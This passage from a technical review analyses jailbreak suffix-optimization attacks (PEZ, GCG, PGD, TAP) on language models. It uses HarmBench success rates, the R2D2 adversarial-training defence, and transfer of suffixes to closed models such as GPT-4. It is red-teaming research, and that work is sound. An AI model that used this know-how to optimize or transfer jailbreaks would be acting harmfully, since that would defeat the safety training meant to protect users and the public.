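HarmBench also introduced a defence, R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), which shows why a model that resists PEZ may still be easy to jailbreak. R2D2 is a form of adversarial training, in which developers attack a model during training and teach it to resist. Mazeika and colleagues kept a pool of 180 harmful requests with suffixes, which they repeatedly updated using GCG against the current version of the model. They then trained the model to make the agreeable opening less likely and a fixed refusal more likely. They also trained it on ordinary chat data to help keep it useful.

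R2D2 and Zephyr were both trained from the base version of Mistral 7B, which makes Zephyr a natural comparison. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) over all 400 behaviours. It also includes Llama 2 70B, whose ASR under PEZ is similar to R2D2's. In the TAP attack, a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request and drops the less promising versions.

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Llama 2 70B |
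|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 62.5% | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% | 37.5% |
| Direct request | 65.8% | 14.2% | 2.8% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% | 13.3% |

R2D2 is less safe than its PEZ results suggest. It resisted PEZ almost completely, about as well as Llama 2 70B, but TAP still succeeded on 60.8% of behaviours, only 5.7 points fewer than on Zephyr and more than four times the rate for Llama 2 70B. The training taught the model to resist suffixes much better than to recognise reworded harmful requests.

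R2D2 complied more often with direct requests than with requests that had a PEZ or GCG suffix. The gap was widest on contextual behaviours, where the ASR was 48.0% for direct requests, 21.0% for GCG and 11.2% for PEZ. This is likely because R2D2 learned to refuse more often when a string of odd tokens follows a request.

PEZ can also understate the vulnerability of models that weren't trained against suffixes. On Llama 2 70B, PEZ succeeded on 3.3% of behaviours and GCG on 37.5%, although both attacks add a suffix and use the same kind of access to the model. A developer who tested only with PEZ would miss most of the successful attacks that a better optimizer can find. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that a low score from one judge doesn't guarantee that a model is safe.

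Including PEZ in an average over many attacks can also make a model look safer than it is. Seven of HarmBench's 16 methods for text models add an optimized suffix. R2D2's average ASR is 2.7% on those seven and 31.4% on the other nine. Mazeika and colleagues ranked R2D2 third for robustness by average ASR, but noted that it improved less against attacks unlike GCG, including TAP. A developer usually learns more from the strongest attack on a model than from the average, since an attacker can choose which method to use.

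### HarmBench and PEZ in 2026

HarmBench is still in wide use. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, list it among five benchmarks that researchers use to attack AI systems in order to find their weaknesses. But many researchers take only the parts they need, and PEZ is often not one of them:

- *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) uses the 200 standard behaviours as part of a pool of 875 requests from several sources.
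- *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses the 159 standard behaviours in the test set to study other attacks on Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini.
- *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) uses HarmBench's code to run GCG and two other attacks on a small DeepSeek reasoning model, but does not run PEZ.

Scores from these papers can't be compared directly with the 2024 averages, because leaving out the contextual or copyright behaviours changes the result.

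Each HarmBench test is also limited to a single prompt, whereas many current attacks use a long conversation in which the attacker adjusts to the model's replies. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) argue in *AMT-X* that benchmarks of this kind understate the risk from such attackers.

There are a few PEZ results for newer models. Lian, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Intrinsic Ethical Vulnerability of Aligned Large Language Models*, used HarmBench's 300 standard and contextual behaviours to compare an attack of their own with 15 baselines, including PEZ. Most of their baseline figures for older models match averages of the scores that HarmBench had already published. The new evidence on PEZ comes from two models:

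| Model | PEZ | Direct request | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 26.00% | 28.33% | 51.67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.67% | 1.67% | 15.67% |

The pattern is the same as in 2024. On Llama 3.1 8B, PEZ and direct requests each had a success rate equivalent to 5 out of 300, compared with 47 out of 300 for GCG. On DeepSeek R1 8B, PEZ did slightly worse than direct requests. GCG did far better than both on each model, though its success rate on Llama 3.1 8B was low.

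A follow-up, *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2026), extended the comparison to DeepSeek R1 70B and two Qwen3 models, with PEZ again among the baselines. It also tested the closed models GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, on which PEZ can't run. A version of GCG that optimizes a suffix on open models and then tries it on others succeeded on none of the requests to GPT-5 and on 31.33% of those to GPT-4.1, compared with 16.33% for direct requests to GPT-4.1. PEZ suffixes could in principle be transferred the same way, but neither HarmBench nor this follow-up tested that.

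## Why PEZ is weak at jailbreaking

On HarmBench, requests with a PEZ suffix succeeded about as often as requests without one, while GCG raised the success rate by 25 points. Three features of PEZ's design may explain its weakness. It computes its gradient at one prompt and applies it to another, it never checks whether a token change lowers the loss, and it searches for text using continuous values, which may not suit text. The task may also contribute, since making a chat model give a particular reply may be harder than matching an image. No comparison so far changes one part of PEZ at a time on a chat model, so most of the evidence comes from related methods and other tasks.

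### The straight-through estimator

Researchers who work on networks with coarse weights call PEZ's way of updating the continuous prompt P with a gradient from the projected prompt P′ the straight-through estimator. By the chain rule, the true gradient of the loss with respect to P is

J · ∇L(P′)

where J is the derivative of the projection, which describes how P′ changes when P moves slightly. A tiny move almost never changes which token is nearest, so J is almost always zero and the true gradient gives no direction at all. The straight-through estimator replaces J with the identity, as though projection did nothing. What remains is ∇L(P′), the gradient that PEZ uses.

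This substitution can bias the search. *PARQ* (2025), a paper on coarse weights, points out that the zero derivative is exact and needs no approximation, and that the bias and instability caused by replacing it with 1 need scrutiny. The risk is probably greater for prompts than for weights. A weight that can only be +1 or −1 just needs a push in the right direction, but a prompt vector has to end up closer to one useful token than to tens of thousands of others. The gradient at the current token is a poor guide to tokens far away.

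The estimator can't be the whole explanation, because PEZ uses the same one for images and does well there. GBDA avoids the mismatch by computing its gradient at the blend of tokens it is adjusting, but it was about as weak as PEZ in both jailbreak comparisons.

A different estimator might not help much either. Schoenbauer, Moro and colleagues (2024) proved in *Custom Gradient Estimators are Straight-Through Estimators in Disguise* that a large class of alternatives to the straight-through estimator train a network in almost the same way as it does, once the step size and starting weights are adjusted. With Adam, a widely used optimizer, they found that no adjustment was needed. The 2023 jailbreak comparison ran PEZ with Adam, but the proof is about network weights, so it is only suggestive for prompts.

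### No check on token changes

PEZ runs the model on P′ at every pass, so it computes the loss of each prompt it visits. However, it has no way to reject a change that makes the loss worse. An implementation can save the best prompt found so far, but the search still continues from the current P, even if that P gives a worse prompt.

Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) show this behaviour in image experiments in *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models*. They generated images from 100 Stable Diffusion prompts, then used several optimizers, including PEZ and GCG, to search for prompts that matched the images. PEZ and GCG each ran for 3,000 steps. PEZ's average prompt during a run was much worse than GCG's, but its best prompts were about as good. It swung widely around good prompts without settling on them, so its result depended on saving the best prompt from the run. GCG found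 a good prompt within about 20 steps and then improved very slowly.

The jailbreak results fit this explanation too. On HarmBench, AutoPrompt and GCG did much better than the three suffix attacks that don't test candidate replacements. But AutoPrompt and GCG also differ from PEZ in changing one token at a time, always starting from real text and using more compute per step, so the comparison can't show how much of their lead comes from testing candidates.

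### Is continuous relaxation unsuited to text?

Continuous relaxation can work for jailbreaks, although both relaxations in the 2023 comparison failed. *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger et al., 2024) described the success of such methods on aligned models as negligible, citing GBDA and PEZ, but introduced a relaxation that was competitive with GCG.

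Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) gives every vocabulary token a weight at each position of the suffix. The weights can't be negative and must add up to one. A gradient step usually breaks these rules, so PGD then moves the weights to the closest values that obey them. This is also a projection, but onto valid weights rather than onto the nearest token. If a step leaves three tokens with weights of 0.9, 0.4 and −0.1, the closest valid weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0, so the third token drops out. PGD narrows the choice of tokens this way, in one example from about 65,000 per position to about 10.

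PGD also limits how evenly the weights can spread, using the Gini index:

1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

where the p's are the weights at one position. The index is 0 when a single token has all the weight and 0.375 for the weights above. A low value keeps the blend close to real text. After each step, PGD takes the token with the largest weight at each position, measures the loss of the resulting text and saves the text if it is the best so far.

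Geisler and colleagues tested PGD, GCG and GBDA on Vicuna-7B and two Falcon models. After 60 seconds of computing per prompt on Vicuna, the ASR was 87% for PGD, 83% for GCG and 40% for GBDA. These figures come with several qualifications:

- The researchers used the lenient refusal-phrase check, and Vicuna sometimes complies without an attack. This may be why GBDA reached 40% even though it barely raised the probability of the target reply.
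- They tuned PGD and GBDA on Vicuna, using 50 prompts.
- GCG ran at 0.3 steps per second, so it had completed only about 18 steps after a minute. PGD had completed about 1,700, though its speed is an average over 25 prompts that it processed in parallel.

Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that relaxation in general is unsuited to text. It is less clear why PGD did better than earlier relaxations. The abstract credits careful control of the error that relaxation introduces, but a version without the limit on spreading did nearly as well. Its loss was 0.092, compared with 0.078 for the full method, which also let the suffix vary in length. That difference is about as large as the standard errors. Geisler and colleagues concluded that most of the gain over GBDA came from the choice of relaxation.

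The PGD experiments did not include PEZ, which differs from PGD in at least two ways that could matter. PEZ moves a vector through embedding space, where it can drift far from every token, while PGD's weights always describe a blend of real tokens. PGD also saves the best real text it finds, which the published PEZ loop does not do.

*Claudini* (2026) compared how well optimizers could force random ten-token outputs from five language models, using the same compute budget for each optimizer. The average loss was 11.21 for PEZ, 9.24 for AutoPrompt, 4.43 for GCG and 4.44 for PGD.

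PEZ was still far behind GCG when both had the same compute budget, so GCG's greater compute is unlikely to be the main reason PEZ lost in 2023. The comparison used default settings and random targets, so better settings might narrow the gap, and compute may still matter somewhat in actual jailbreaks. PGD also uses relaxation and tied with GCG, which counts against the argument that relaxation methods are weak in general.

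The result also complicates the argument about testing candidates. AutoPrompt tests many candidates at each step, but its loss was closer to PEZ's than to GCG's, so testing hundreds of candidates isn't enough for a low loss. It isn't necessary either, because PGD matched GCG while measuring only one real text per step. Some check on real text may still be important.

### Forcing a reply and matching an image

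A prompt for an image can be partly right. If the picture shows a forest, "trees", "green" and "moss" each bring the prompt closer to it, in almost any order. The target-string loss, however, stays high unless the model gives a good probability to every token of one particular opening of a response. If few suffixes achieve that, an optimizer that wanders is much less likely to find one.

The best evidence that the task matters is that PEZ does worse than GCG at jailbreaking but did better in the image experiments of Williams and colleagues, where its prompts produced pictures closer to the originals. GCG scored only slightly higher on the CLIP similarity that both were optimizing, even though it tested 512 candidates per step and PEZ tested none. Bias against GCG is unlikely to explain these results, since J. Zico Kolter co-wrote both this paper and the one that introduced GCG.

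Random search, which replaces tokens without using a gradient, did about as well as GCG on these images. This suggests that good image prompts are plentiful enough to find without much guidance. A high CLIP score also doesn't guarantee that a prompt recovers the picture. An ordinary captioning model had a lower CLIP score than any of the optimizers, but it beat them all on one of the two measures of image similarity and roughly matched PEZ on the other.

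Williams and colleagues noted the contrast with jailbreaking and suggested that it could come from the models or from the shape of the loss, but they left the cause open. Their experiment can't separate these explanations, because the image task uses CLIP's text encoder and the jailbreak task uses a chat model. The random-output comparison helps a little, because PEZ still did badly when the models didn't have to comply with a harmful request. Safety training therefore isn't needed to produce the gap. Zou and colleagues also reported, informally, that attacking chat models with soft prompts is fairly easy. If so, soft prompts can produce the target replies, and the hard part is finding real tokens that do the same.

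The most plausible explanation is that PEZ doesn't reject token changes that make the prompt worse. This does little harm when many prompts score well, but a lot when few do, as in jailbreaking. This is an inference, and a direct test would be to run PEZ on a single language model, with some targets that many prompts can reach and some that few can, and then repeat the runs with a rule that rejects changes that raise the loss.

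### PEZ in research from 2026

Two papers from 2026 also discuss PEZ, but neither adds much evidence. In *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) studied suffixes that suppress a model's refusal direction, a pattern in its internal activations linked to refusing. They wrote that PEZ "underperformed for jailbreak purposes" in their own testing, but gave no setup or numbers. Their finding agrees with the earlier results but doesn't show why PEZ underperforms.

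They also built a relaxation called Soft-GCG, which handles tokens much as GBDA does. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, it took about 2.5 minutes, compared with 81 minutes for GCG, and had a higher ASR. This adds only weak evidence that relaxation can work, because they measured ASR only with the refusal-phrase check. Elsewhere in the paper, a GCG suffix scored 76% on that check but 0% with HarmBench's judge, and requests with no suffix scored 39% and 0%. A method can therefore score high on the phrase check even though it may produce very few harmful replies.

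The other paper, *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026), is a bachelor's thesis from ETH Zürich. Akar asked whether a suffix can have the same effect as a steering vector, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Akar listed PEZ as one of three variants of or alternatives to GCG, but built the new method on GCG and reported no experiment with PEZ.

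One of Akar's tests bears on the problem PEZ was meant to solve. The task was to make small models answer English prompts in German. Soft suffixes succeeded on 70% to 97% of 30 prompts, depending on the model and the strength of the steering vector. When Akar replaced the finished soft suffixes with their nearest tokens, the models never replied in German. This shows that projecting onto tokens only at the end of optimization can fail, but it doesn't show whether PEZ would have succeeded.

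### Practical limits on PEZ as a threat

An attacker needs the target model's weights to run PEZ, and anyone with the weights has better options, including GCG. They can also modify the model itself. When Cakar and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Llama-2-7B-Chat's activations, HarmBench's judge classified 62% of the replies as harmful, without any adversarial suffix.

PEZ's output is also easy to notice. Wen and colleagues acknowledged that its prompts can contain uninterpretable tokens, and their classification prompts were not coherent English. A filter could look for such text by measuring perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log probability that a language model gives to each token. If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 1,000, the perplexity is 1,000. Ordinary sentences usually score far lower. None of the PEZ experiments described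 so far includes such a filter, so they don't provide a detection rate.

An attacker could still try to find a suffix on an open model and use it on a closed one. Zou and colleagues did this with GCG suffixes from the open models Vicuna and Guanaco. For 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5, at least one suffix worked. The figure was 46.9% for GPT-4 but only 2.1% for Claude 2. Neither they nor the later jailbreak comparisons tested whether PEZ suffixes transfer. They seem unlikely to transfer well, given how rarely they work on the model they were made for.

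PEZ's classification prompts, by contrast, carried over to larger models. On T5-LM-XL, a Google model with 3 billion parameters, prompts optimized on GPT-2 Large raised accuracy on film reviews from 52.75% to 63.30%. But those prompts only had to push a model towards one of two answers, and the models had not been trained to resist them. A jailbreak suffix has to overcome refusals that each developer trained separately, so the classification results are a poor guide to whether PEZ suffixes would transfer.
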